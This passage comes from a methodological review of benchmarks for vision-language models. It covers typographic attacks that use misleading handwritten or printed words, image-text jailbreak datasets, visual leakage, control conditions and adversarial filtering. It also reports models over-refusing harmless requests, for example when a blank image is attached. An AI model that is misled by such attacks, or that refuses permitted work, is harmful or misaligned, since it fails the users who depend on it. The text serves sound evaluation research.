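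None of SCAM's contributors was trying to mislead a particular system. An attacker would choose a word that made the system do something useful to them, and would try other words or positions if the first one failed. SCAM's failure rates may therefore be lower than those a determined attacker would achieve. They may also be higher than the rates for text that is in a scene by accident, because most of that text doesn't name a wrong answer that the model can choose.

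### How RTA-100 and PAINT differ

Azuma and Matsui left fewer choices to the photographer when they built RTA-100, according to *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*. They took each misleading word from the names of the other objects in the dataset. Before taking any pictures, they also randomly chose each item's lettering style from three options, and its tag colour and pen colour from four options each. They then photographed the tagged objects from 10 cm to 2 m away with an iPhone X.

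Choosing at random in advance keeps a photographer from favouring tag colours that stand out, and lets an evaluator compare colours. Each colour should appear in about 250 of the 1,000 photographs, so the margin of error on the difference between two colours is about ±9 points at 50% accuracy. The 48 combinations of lettering, tag and pen have about 21 photographs each, which is too few to compare them. With only one phone, an evaluator can't tell whether the camera affects accuracy.

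Shooting distance matters because text that fills more of the image misleads models more. A tag photographed from 2 m covers only 1/400 of the image area it would cover from 10 cm, so designers should measure the text's size in each image, as Westerhoff and colleagues did.

The PAINT dataset contains 110 photographs and is named after a defence that Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested on them in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*. They asked in-house annotators to write the name of a common object or animal on a sticky note, put it on a different object and take a picture with the object in the centre and the text visible. The annotators could choose any object and any word.

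Some of the people labelling objects chose words close to the correct one, such as "ruler" for calipers, "pineapple" for an artichoke and "CPU" for a graphics processor. These labels resemble deliberate deception more than a clock labelled "taxi" does, but the results are harder to interpret. A model that calls the calipers a ruler may have followed the label, or it may confuse the two tools anyway. An evaluator needs a photograph of the same scene without the label to tell which happened.

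Scores on staged datasets also depend on how evaluators run the test. Azuma and Matsui report that a CLIP model without a defence averaged 47% on PAINT, RTA-100 and Materzynska+. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports 63%, 66% and 54% on the same datasets, an average of 61%. The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP or different lists of candidate labels. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates and 1% of the time with a hundred, so designers should publish the candidate labels with the photographs.

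### Found images and mixed sources

Found images show scenes that nobody arranged for the test. One recent benchmark combines them with other sources. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TSHA*, test whether models recognise hazards in the home, such as a cable across a walkway. The benchmark contains no attacks, but robustness benchmarks that mix sources face the same problems. It has 66,668 questions, most of them for training:

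| Source | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets of indoor photographs | 22,858 | 392 |
| Frames from internet videos | 21,058 | 296 |
| New photographs by volunteers | 7,034 | 102 |
| AI-generated images | 13,704 | 210 |
| AI-generated panoramas | 307 | 307 |
| AI-generated videos | 0 | 400 |
| **Total** | **64,961** | **1,707** |

Yu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for relying on simulated scenes. In their own benchmark, real images account for 78% of training questions but only 46% of test questions, so a model's overall score depends more on generated scenes than on real ones. Scoring each source separately would show whether a model does worse on real images.

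Yu and colleagues used the generated images for severe or rare hazards, such as open flames or water near electrical equipment. The 20 volunteers were told to photograph ordinary rooms instead of staging dramatic scenes. The existing datasets supplied many images of rooms without hazards, which are needed to measure false alarms.

#### Licences, consent and privacy

Staged photographs are the simplest to handle legally and ethically. Ilharco and colleagues obtained each annotator's consent to use the images for research and release them publicly, and the photographs show no faces. Westerhoff and colleagues publish SCAM under a stated licence, with a contact for takedown requests and a log of updates. If they remove or correct images, later scores will come from a slightly different dataset, so evaluators should state which version they used.

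Designers who use found images have to check the terms for each source. The person who uploaded a video may not own everything in it, and the people it shows did not agree to be part of a benchmark. Yu and colleagues screened their internet images for faces, readable private text, addresses, licence plates and personal documents. They redact or remove sensitive images, or release only a description of the data when sharing the image would be inappropriate.

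These precautions can make a benchmark less useful. Other researchers can't repeat a test on an image if they have only a description of it. In a typographic benchmark, removing readable text could also remove what misleads the model. Designers should therefore decide what to redact before they calculate scores, and test models on the released version.

#### Few sources and uneven coverage

Yu and colleagues extracted 12,971 frames from 60 videos, or about 216 per video. Exact duplicates were rare (0.008%), but between 8% and 33% of neighbouring frames were near-duplicates, depending on how strictly the researchers defined them. Frames that look different can still show the same home. If results from the same video had a correlation of 0.1, the full set would provide about as much information as 576 independent images.

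Sixty videos and 20 volunteers can also cover only a few households. The designers count 58 types of scene, but that doesn't show whether the homes are in one country or many. Kitchens, wiring and the language on packaging all vary between countries. To limit cultural skew, designers can record the country and language of each image and set a minimum number of images for each group they want to cover.

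Coverage of hazards is also uneven, even with the generated images. Electrical hazards and the risk of slipping, tripping or falling make up 59% of the 12,720 hazards the researchers counted. Hazards specific to children and other vulnerable people appear 71 times (0.6%), and only one of these involves a child with access to a dangerous object or substance. The low count may reflect how often such scenes appear in the sources, but it is too small to measure how well a model recognises them.

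Label errors add to the uncertainty. GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers, and two people checked a 10% sample. One found inconsistent labels in 1.1% of the items and the other in 4.3%. If these rates held for the test set, about 19 to 73 of its 1,707 questions would have a wrong or doubtful answer.

#### Overlap with training data

Models are trained on huge numbers of web images, so their training data may include test images taken from existing sources. About half of TSHA's test questions on real images use NYU v2 and MIT Indoor Scenes, two public datasets that are much older than the models. A model trained on these photographs may not have been trained on the questions about hazards, but the scenes may still be easier for it.

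If a model does much better on old photographs than on new ones, the old ones may overlap with its training data. TSHA's test set has only 51 new photographs, with two questions each. At 80% accuracy, the difference in accuracy between the 102 questions on new photographs and the 392 on old ones has a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points, even if all the questions are independent, so this comparison could reveal only a large effect. The two groups may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

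Overlap can also arise between a benchmark's own training and test sets. Yu and colleagues describe the panoramas as reserved for evaluation, but they list 307 panorama questions in the training set and the same number in the test set. If these are the same questions, a model trained on TSHA would already have seen 18% of the test. That could explain only part of the improvement from training, because the largest gain, 18.3 points for a small Qwen model, came mainly from yes/no and multiple-choice questions, none of which use panoramas. Designers should put all the frames from one video in either the training set or the test set, because near-duplicates could otherwise end up in both.

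### Attacks written by people

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model fail. Unlike SCAM's contributors, they can see the model's response and change their approach. Organisers of a public competition need to report at least the number of participants, attempts and successes, because a success rate per participant means something different from a success rate per attempt.

In a hypothetical competition, 500 people make 50,000 attempts to attack a model, and 2,000 of these succeed. The success rate per attempt is 4%, which makes the model look fairly robust. But if 300 participants succeed at least once, the success rate per person is 60%. The rate per person is more relevant to a company that expects persistent attackers. It also depends on how long the competition lasts, since more time allows more attempts.

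Attacks by the same person tend to be similar, as do photographs by the same photographer. If 100 people wrote 20 successful attacks each, and the correlation between the results of attacks by the same person were 0.3, the 2,000 attacks would provide about as much statistical information as 300 independent ones. Participants who share ideas make the attacks even more alike. A prize for each success also encourages people to submit small variations on an attack that already works. Offering prizes for new kinds of attack instead encourages variety.

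*Adversarial VQA* (2021) applies this approach to visual question answering (VQA), without harmful requests. People wrote questions about an image, trying to find one that a model would answer wrongly. Other people then checked that the question had a clear answer. The images were ordinary photographs, so the human effort went into the questions.

### Keeping only what a model gets wrong

Designers can also look for difficult items by running a model on many candidates and keeping only those it gets wrong. Three well-known benchmarks do this in different ways:

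| Benchmark | Candidates | Filter | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs from websites | ResNet-50 classifiers | Remove unclear images |
| Adversarial VQA | Questions that people write about images | The VQA model that they try to fool | Write and check the questions |
| NaturalBench | Pairs of similar photographs with captions | Models that match images with captions | Check questions written by a language model |

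Each item in *NaturalBench* (2024) has two photographs and two questions, and the correct answer to each question differs between the photographs. Under the benchmark's strictest rule, a model must answer all four combinations correctly. A model that ignores the images always fails because it gives the same answer for both photographs, while random guessing on yes/no questions would pass 1 in 16 items.

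Filtering saves effort because it removes items that nearly every model gets right. However, the resulting set is harder for the filtering model than for others. In an invented example, models A and B both answer 80% of 10,000 candidates correctly:

| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B right | 7,200 | 800 |
| B wrong | 800 | 1,200 |

If the designer keeps the 2,000 items that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 40%. Using B as the filter instead reverses the scores. The two models are equally accurate, so the apparent 40-point gap comes entirely from the choice of filter.

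Leaving the filtering model, A, out of the ranking doesn't solve the problem, because other models may share its mistakes. Suppose model C is right on 85% of all candidates but was trained on much the same data as A, so it gets only 30% of A's failures right. Model D is right on 80% of all candidates but makes different mistakes and gets 45% of A's failures right. The filtered benchmark would score D 15 points above C, although C is more accurate on the full set of candidates.

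A generative model that samples its answers may also fail an item by chance. If it answers a question correctly in 70% of attempts, a single wrong answer could put that question in the benchmark. The model would probably get it right the next time, so its own score would be above zero. Designers can avoid this by running the filter several times and keeping only the items the model consistently gets wrong.

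As with ImageNet-D, a score on ImageNet-A or another filtered set doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. A designer can recover the overall accuracy by also testing a random sample of the discarded items:

overall accuracy = share kept × accuracy on kept items + share discarded × accuracy on discarded items

For model B, this is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%, its true accuracy. Testing 200 of the 8,000 discarded items would give a margin of about ±3.4 points. The designer therefore needs to record how many candidates the filter removed and keep some of them. Using several filtering models from different families also helps, because the benchmark then depends less on any one model's mistakes.

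### The cost of each usable item

Much of the work on these datasets was unpaid, so their real cost is hard to estimate. Volunteers labelled SCAM's images, and TSHA's 20 volunteers contributed about 178 usable photographs each. If finding an object, writing a word, taking the picture and labelling it took five minutes per item, SCAM's 1,162 items would have required about 97 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that work would cost about $1.70 per item.

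The cost also depends on how many candidates designers discard:

cost per usable item = cost per candidate/share of candidates kept

About 82% of the video frames that Yu and colleagues extracted ended up in TSHA, so discarded frames added little to the cost of each frame kept. Keeping only the items that a model gets wrong can be far more expensive. If each candidate costs $0.50 and the model gets 5% of them wrong, each usable item costs $10. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, each usable item costs $50. When people write the candidates, as in Adversarial VQA, they need more attempts per item as the target model improves. When the candidates are existing photographs, much of the extra work is computation, and people need to check only the photographs that the model gets wrong.

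## Checking that the image affects the answer

A benchmark can contain thousands of varied images and still not test image-text robustness if a model can answer from the text alone. For example, if a picture shows online gambling and the text asks for help with an illegal gambling site, a model can refuse without using the picture. Designers therefore have to check that the image affects the answer by testing the same items with parts removed or replaced.

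### Visual leakage

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, proposed a simple test for text that gives away what the image shows (visual leakage). A safety classifier J judges the image and text together, and then the text alone. A harmful pair leaks if the text is enough for the same verdict:

J(text, image) = J(text) = unsafe

They applied the test to four jailbreak benchmarks, using Llama Guard 3 as the classifier. The last column is calculated from the published rates and the size of each set.

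| Benchmark | Items | Pair harmful | Pair and text alone both harmful | Harmful only with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 500 | 54.80% | 54.40% | 2 items |
| JailbreakV, plain requests | about 280 | 65.36% | 65.00% | 1 item |
| HarmBench, image subset | 110 | 30.91% | 30.00% | 1 item |
| VLSafe | 1,110 | 91.35% | 91.08% | 3 items |

(This SafeBench is not the larger benchmark of the same name in PHANTOM.) The image changed the verdict in only about seven of some 1,500 harmful pairs.

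A classifier that made little use of images would produce the same result, so Hu and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o. The difference between the two rates was still zero on VLSafe but grew to between 3.6 and 5.0 points on the other three benchmarks. At least 92% of the harmful pairs in each benchmark still had harmful text. The test also misses any pair that the classifier wrongly labels safe. Llama Guard labeled 76 of the 110 HarmBench pairs safe, and some of these may be harmful because of the image.

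Leaking items can still be hard. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the average attack success rate was 47.18% when the text stated the harmful intent and 32.25% when the risk was mainly in the image. The two groups contain different items, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that leakage is a problem mainly because the score doesn't measure what the designer intended, whether or not the score is too low.

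### Safety training without images

Leakage can make a defence look better than it is. Hu and colleagues trained models to respond safely, using either text alone or image-text pairs. Some versions imitated example responses, while others learned from preferences, meaning pairs of better and worse responses. These are the safety rates (the share of responses judged safe) for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Safety training | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
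|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| Examples, text only | 95.8% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| Examples, image-text pairs | 81.9% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| Preferences, text only | 90.1% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Preferences, image-text pairs | 97.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 27.0% |

On the three leaking benchmarks, the model trained on text-only examples scored above 95%, about level with the models trained on image-text pairs. On VLSBench, which Hu and colleagues designed to avoid leakage, it scored lower than they did. The two preference-trained versions give the cleanest comparison because they used the same data with and without the images. Leaving out the images lowered scores by 2 to 7 points on the leaking benchmarks and by 13 on VLSBench.

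The results for Qwen2-VL-7B are less clear. Its safety rate on VLSBench rose from 13.8% to 67.4% after training on text-only examples and to 78.4% after training on image-text pairs. Text-only training produced about five sixths of the improvement seen with image-text pairs, even though VLSBench's texts are harmless. The model may have learned to apply safety rules to images, or it may have become more cautious in general. VLSBench can't distinguish these explanations because all its pairs are supposed to be harmful.

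### How VLSBench avoids leakage

Hu and colleagues built VLSBench in four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote a harmful request and an image description for each of a list of dangerous objects and situations. In parallel, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B wrote harmful requests for existing images, most of them real.
2. GPT-4o reworded each request so that the text was harmless on its own. It then removed requests that were still harmful or had lost their meaning.
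3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the descriptions. Qwen2-VL-72B checked each picture and revised the prompt until the picture matched.
4. GPT-4o removed pairs that didn't fit together or were safe, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand.

The result is 2,241 pairs in six categories and 19 subcategories. In one pair, a picture of drugs and syringes accompanies a question about getting fast results with "this equipment". The texts are all different, but there are only 1,957 different images, so some small groups of pairs share an image.

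Only the image, or its combination with the text, makes these items dangerous, so image-generation errors matter more here than in a benchmark where the text leaks the danger. If the syringes are missing or unrecognisable, the item becomes an ordinary question, and a helpful answer may count as a failure. Reporting separate scores for generated and existing images would show whether this affects the results.

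VLSBench also depends heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote many of the requests, reworded and filtered them, and judged the responses. The benchmark is probably missing harmful pairs that GPT-4o failed to recognise. GPT-4o was also tested, and its safety rate was only 21.4%. It had already judged these pairs harmful during filtering, so most of its failures can't be due to an inability to recognise the danger when asked directly.

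### Control conditions

A control condition changes one part of an item and leaves the rest alone. A benchmark for generative models needs five:

| Condition | What the model receives | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The same text without an image | The text alone causes the failure or reveals the answer |
| Image only | The same image with a fixed neutral prompt | The image alone causes the failure |
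| Neutral image | The same text with a blank or unrelated image | Any attached image would have the same effect |
| Attack removed | The same scene without the misleading or harmful part | The scene itself is too difficult |
| Harmless request | The same image with a harmless text | The model refuses whenever it sees a sensitive image |

NoSCAM is a control with the attack removed, and MemeSafetyBench includes a text-only control. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) uses the fixed prompt "Describe the image." with pictures of harmful or harmless written instructions, so any difference in the responses has to come from the picture. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) combines eight image conditions with three kinds of text. For 1,000 items, this would require 24,000 responses per model. Most designers could run the text-only and neutral-image controls on every item and the other conditions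 on a random sample of a few hundred.

When a prompt is harmful only because its image and text are combined, removing the image also removes the harm. *MSTS* (2025), a set of 400 such prompts, therefore includes equivalent text-only versions. The two models tested on both versions misunderstood the image-text prompts and responded unsafely to them more often than with the text-only versions.

#### A blank image is not neutral

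Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank white image to 100 harmless requests that sound harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them without the image and 63% with it. The refusal rate rose from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On plainly harmless instructions, only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate rose by more than two percentage points.

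These 100 requests covered only two of the source benchmark's ten categories. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 30 requests from each category and concluded that the first sample had understated the effect. The effect also depended on the image's colour and size. One open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, refused 54% of requests without an image, 73% with a small blank image and 86% with a large one. Adding a similar amount of filler text didn't raise its refusal rate, so input length was not the cause. Three other open models showed no such effect.

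On harmful requests, the blank image lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 18 points. An evaluator who uses only a blank image as the baseline could therefore overestimate how much the attack image contributes. It is safer to run both a text-only condition and several neutral images of the same size as the originals.

#### The wording of the text-only condition

Text-only results depend on the prompt. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions about images and found that current models often described the missing picture as if it were there. GPT-5.1 answered more questions correctly when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing than when it did and asked for a guess. A control that asks the model to guess may therefore miss some leakage.

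Removing the image from jailbreak items can increase refusals. On 200 VLSBench items, Qwen2-VL-7B refused 1% of requests with the image and 19.5% without it, although the texts are harmless. Many of the responses counted as refusals may have been remarks that the image was missing. A judge needs a separate label for such responses.

### Splitting a failure rate between image and text

With a neutral-image control, an evaluator can divide a failure rate into two parts:

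part due to the text = failure rate with the neutral image

part due to the image = failure rate with the original image − failure rate with the neutral image

In this invented example, each benchmark has 500 harmful requests:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with the original image | 40% | 40% |
| Part due to the text | 36% | 8% |
| Part due to the image | 4 points | 32 points |

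The model fails equally often on benchmarks A and B, but only a tenth of its failures on A depend on the image, compared with four fifths on B. A defence that works only on text could greatly improve the score on A and hardly change it on B.

The part due to the image is a net figure. In benchmark A, the original images might turn 35 safe responses into failures and 15 failures into safe responses, a net change of 20 out of 500. McNemar's test gives 20²/50 = 8, so the effect is small but statistically significant. Evaluators should publish both counts because the net figure hides the failures that images prevent, which can happen when the model misreads an image.

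This calculation doesn't work for items like those in VLSBench, where the text is harmless on its own. With a neutral image there is nothing to refuse, so the failure rate is close to zero by definition. The formula would attribute every failure to the image, even for a model that ignores images. For these items, the evaluator should instead compare how often the model refuses or warns when the same text comes with a dangerous image and with a harmless one. A model that ignores images would have the same rate in both cases.

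Replacing the image with a written caption can help show whether a model fails because it misreads the picture. Hu and colleagues tried this on the 200 VLSBench items and concluded that captions make models safer, but the evidence is weak for the two vision-language models they tested. Qwen2-VL-7B's safety rate rose 6.5 points, from 16.0% to 22.5%, but the margin of error on that change is about ±8 points, treating the two conditions as independent. InternVL2.5-8B's safety rate fell from 17.0% to 11.5%.

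### The same problem in ordinary benchmarks

Researchers had already found this problem in benchmarks without attacks. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied tests in which a CLIP-type model chooses between a correct caption and a slightly altered one. Many of the altered captions made no sense, such as "The grass is eating the horse." Two text models that scored captions only for plausibility or grammar beat all 17 CLIP models in the study on nine of ten existing tasks, without using the images.

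For their own benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write plausible wrong captions, and people removed any that were true of the image. The researchers then compared the scores each text model gave the correct and wrong captions. For every item where the correct caption scored higher, they kept one where the wrong caption scored higher by a similar amount. On the remaining 7,512 items, both text models scored about 50%, the same as random guessing.

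This filtering removed only the clues that the two filter models could use. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested other models on SugarCrepe without images. The best scored 82.4%, while a CLIP model that used the images scored 72.9%. A text model from the same family as one of the filters scored 68.5%, while the filter scored 52.7%. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking correct and wrong captions from the same kind of source, and having models match several images with several captions at once.

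VLSBench could have the same weakness, since GPT-4o both reworded the requests and checked them for leakage. A classifier from another model family might still detect clues in the text. The check is also worth running on SCAM, where the correct labels and attack words come from different lists. A text-only model given only the two options should be right about half the time.

For questions with written answers, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar. On MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, Google's text-only GeminiPro scored 42.9% without images, almost as much as its vision version did with them (44.4%). To build MMStar, the researchers gave 22,401 existing questions to eight language models and discarded those that more than two models answered correctly. That left 11,607, from which people selected 1,500. The researchers also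 proposed measuring multi-modal gain, a model's score with images minus its score without them. For Sphinx-X-MoE on MMMU, the gain was 44.8 − 43.6 = 1.2 points.

The problem persists in recent evaluations. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images.

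Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without its image. This eliminated about three quarters of each of three benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already tried to filter out such questions. However, the rule also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently among four options would produce at least one correct answer on 58% of questions, so the 75% removed from MMMU-Pro considerably overstates the leakage. Repeating each question several times with the options reordered would separate most lucky guesses from answers based on real clues.

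The order of the models changed on two of the three cleaned benchmarks, but the models that swapped places ended up only one or two points apart. With about 430 and 510 questions in those benchmarks, these differences are well within the margin of error. The change was clearer on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro disappeared.

Designers can keep questions that are answerable from the text and report results on them separately. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, labels 2,363 questions as requiring the image and 185 as answerable from the text, and gives results for each group. Readers can then see how much the text-answerable questions contribute to the overall result.

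### Refusing harmless requests

A jailbreak benchmark with only harmful items gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. One text-only training method that Hu and colleagues tested gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a safety rate of over 99% on SafeBench and VLSafe, but the model then scored zero on two tests of general ability, where it repeated itself instead of answering. They also found that adding a safety instruction raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's safety rate on 500 VLSBench items from 6.6% to 44.5%. Without harmless items, we can't tell how much of this gain came from better recognition of danger and how much from general caution.

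A benchmark therefore needs a second score, the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless items that a model refuses. The harmless items should resemble the harmful ones in topic, image and wording, because the blank-image results show that a model can answer plain instructions normally and still refuse many harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

One way to check this is to pair the same text with two images, one that makes the request dangerous and one that doesn't. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for safety training, uses this design to address two opposite faults: overlooking a danger in the image and reading too much into a sensitive picture. In a benchmark, a model would pass a pair only if it responded safely to the dangerous version and helpfully to the harmless one. A model that always refused would score zero, as would one that never refused. A model that ignored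 the image and refused at random with probability r would pass r(1 − r) of the pairs, or 25% at most.

The method for detecting refusals also affects the result. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) measures over-refusal on the harmless questions in VLGuard, an image-text safety dataset, by searching responses for phrases such as "I cannot". The list also includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can appear in helpful answers, so the paper treats its rates as upper limits. The true rates could still be higher, because the search would miss refusals that use none of the listed phrases. Human labels for a few hundred responses would show how large both errors are.

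Typographic benchmarks need a similar second score. A defence that makes a model ignore all writing in an image would score well on SCAM, but the model could no longer read a road sign or a medicine label. Evaluators can test for this with the same photographs by asking what is written on the note instead of what the object is.

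## Whether synthetic and real items give the same result

Software can make thousands of test items in the time a person needs to photograph a few dozen, so benchmark designers would like to know whether synthetic items can replace photographs. Synthetic items were harder than real ones in some published studies and easier in others, but most of the studies also changed something besides how the items were made.

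### Three kinds of agreement

Two versions of a benchmark can give a model the same average failure rate, which matters for estimating how often it will fail in use. They can rank models in the same order, which is enough for choosing between them. They can also make a model fail on the same items, which matters to a developer who wants to find and fix its weaknesses.

One kind of agreement doesn't guarantee another. In a paired set of n scenes, let b be the number of scenes where only the real attack succeeds and c the number where only the synthetic one does. Then:

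synthetic failure rate − real failure rate = (c − b)/n

share of scenes with different outcomes = (b + c)/n

Suppose b and c are both 20 in a set of 100 scenes, and both attacks succeed in another 10. Each attack has a success rate of 30%, but the outcome differs in 40 scenes. An evaluator who saw only the averages would think the two versions were interchangeable.

Rankings depend on how much the difference between versions varies from model to model. Let g be a model's accuracy on real items minus its accuracy on synthetic ones. For two models A and B:

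A's lead on synthetic items = A's lead on real items − (g_A − g_B)

If synthetic items lowered every model's accuracy by an extra 10 points, every failure rate would be 10 points too high, but the ranking would still be correct. A ranking goes wrong when the way the items were made affects some models more than others.

### Average failure rates on SCAM

SynthSCAM shows the same scenes and words as SCAM but replaces the handwriting with a computer font, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The 99 CLIP-type models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested lost an average of 26 points of accuracy with handwriting and 36 with the computer font. The 12 generative models did slightly worse with handwriting. Their average accuracy was 98.6% with a blank note, 72.0% with handwriting and 74.4% with the computer font.

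Westerhoff and colleagues describe synthetic attacks as being as effective as real ones. This is about right for generative models, but for CLIP-type models the synthetic attack caused a nearly 40% larger drop in accuracy. A designer who used SynthSCAM to estimate how often handwriting misleads a CLIP-type model would overestimate the rate by about 10 percentage points.

The reversal also affects comparisons between the two types of model. CLIP-type models that scored over 90% on the blank notes averaged about 69% on the handwritten notes and 57% on the synthetic ones, which used a computer font. The generative models led them by 3 points on the handwritten notes and 17 on the synthetic ones.

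One plausible explanation is that CLIP-type models read printed letters more easily than handwriting, and a word can mislead a model only if the model can read it. Some of the weakest models in the study fit this explanation. One small model, trained on a medium-sized dataset, scored 88% with blank notes, 90% with handwriting and 91% with the computer font, so neither attack lowered its score. Such models also reduce the average drop across all 99 models.

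The level of detail at which a model processes an image may play a part too. Many CLIP-type models divide an image into square patches, and the last number in their names is the width of a patch in pixels. Four models trained on the same data had these accuracies:

| Model | Handwritten | Synthetic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 74.7% | 56.2% | 18.5 points |
| ViT-B-16 | 69.2% | 52.3% | 16.9 points |
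| ViT-g-14 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 14.9 points |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 70.9% | 58.9% | 12.0 points |

The gap was largest for the model with the coarsest patches. Perhaps that model misses the details of handwriting but can still read a clear font. Four models are too few to be sure, especially since they also differ in size.

If this is the reason, it affects what researchers conclude about model design. Westerhoff and colleagues concluded from the handwritten photographs that smaller patches generally make a model more vulnerable. ViT-B-32 was 3.8 points ahead of ViT-bigG-14 on those photographs but 2.8 points behind it on the synthetic versions. With SynthSCAM alone, researchers would have found much weaker evidence for an effect of patch size.

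### Rankings on SCAM

Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings of N models are:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(N(N² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For the 12 generative models on SCAM and SynthSCAM, the squared differences add up to 13.5, so ρ is 1 − 81/1,716, or 0.95. For the ten CLIP-type models in the main results table, ρ is also 0.95.

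To judge whether 0.95 is high, we can compare it with the correlation between two photographed datasets, SCAM and RTA-100. Westerhoff and colleagues tested the same models on both and found a correlation of 0.97 for the generative models and 0.95 for the ten CLIP-type models. SynthSCAM therefore reproduced SCAM's ranking about as well as a different set of photographs did, although SynthSCAM shows the same scenes as SCAM, which makes agreement easier.

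High correlations are easier to reach when models differ widely, and the accuracy of the generative models on SCAM ranged from 39.5% to 96.8%. The seven most robust models kept the same order on SynthSCAM, except for two that were 0.2 points apart on SCAM and swapped places. Most of the changes in rank were among the five least robust models.

Two pairs of models show what a correlation of 0.95 can hide:

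| Model | SCAM | RTA-100 | SynthSCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 56.2% |
| ViT-L-14 (CommonPool) | 74.7% | 65.8% | 68.6% |
| LLaVA-7B v1.6 | 58.4% | 51.2% | 61.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 52.0% | 50.5% | 64.8% |

The two CLIP-type models scored almost the same on both photographed datasets, but ViT-L-14 led by 12.4 points on the synthetic one. With 1,162 scenes, the margin of error on that lead is at most about ±4 points, so an evaluator using only the synthetic dataset would have reported a clear difference that doesn't appear in the results on photographs.

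Of the two generative models, LLaVA-7B scored 6.4 points higher than Gemma3-12B on SCAM but 3.4 points lower on SynthSCAM. Sampling error can't explain this swing of almost 10 points, since it would be around ±6 points even if the four results were independent. Gemma3-12B answered correctly on about 150 more scenes when the word was in a computer font. It ranked second to last on both SCAM and RTA-100 but tied for eighth on SynthSCAM.

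The standard deviation of g was about 4.5 points in both groups of models, so the values of g for two models would typically differ by √2 × 4.5, or 6.4 points. As a rough guide, a lead of less than about 12 points on SynthSCAM, roughly twice that difference, does not reliably show which of two models is more robust to handwriting. Larger synthetic sets would not help much, because sampling error accounts for only a little over one point of the standard deviation. Most of the variation comes from the models' different reactions to the font.

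### Which scenes fail

Westerhoff and colleagues also compared the outcomes scene by scene. The first four rows of the next table are their counts, averaged over the models in each group, and the other rows are calculated from those averages. The CLIP-type column includes only models that scored over 90% with blank notes.

| | CLIP-type | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 341 | 201 |
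| Only the handwritten attack succeeds | 18 | 124 |
| Only the synthetic attack succeeds | 154 | 96 |
| Neither succeeds | 648 | 741 |
| **Same outcome** | **85%** | **81%** |
| **Handwritten successes that also succeed synthetically** | **95%** | **62%** |
| **Synthetic successes that also succeed in handwriting** | **69%** | **68%** |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.69** | **0.52** |

Most attacks fail on both the synthetic and the real version of a scene, so the share of scenes with the same outcome overstates agreement. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, shows moderate agreement for generative models and somewhat higher agreement for CLIP-type models.

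Average failure rates on synthetic and handwritten text are closer for the generative models than for CLIP-type models, but the results on individual scenes agree less often. In 124 cases only one version of the text misled the generative models, and in 96 only the other did. These cases nearly cancel out, so the failure rates differ by only 2.4 points. For CLIP-type models, the synthetic text in SynthSCAM is misleading in nearly every scene where handwriting is, and also in many where handwriting isn't.

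A developer could therefore test a CLIP-type model with synthetic notes and then photograph only the scenes in which the model fails. About a third of those scenes would be false alarms, but this method would miss few real failures. On a generative model, the same method would miss 38% of the scenes in which real handwritten notes cause a failure.

Some of this disagreement may come from option order or handwriting rather than the font. A generative model can change its answer when the two options are swapped, and Westerhoff and colleagues assigned the option letters at random. If they did so separately for each version, the change in order may explain some of the differences. The same word handwritten by two people on the same note might also produce different results. Photographing a few hundred scenes twice, with different writers, would show how much agreement to expect between two real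 versions. Without that baseline, we can't say how much of the 19% disagreement for generative models is due to the synthetic text.

### How far SCAM supports synthetic attacks

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are "a reliable proxy" for evaluating robustness and reduce the need to collect more handwritten examples. The rankings support this conclusion best, as long as the models differ widely in robustness. The average failure rates support it for generative models but not for CLIP-type ones. The scene-by-scene results support it only partly, since more than a third of the handwritten attacks that fool a generative model don't work in the computer font.

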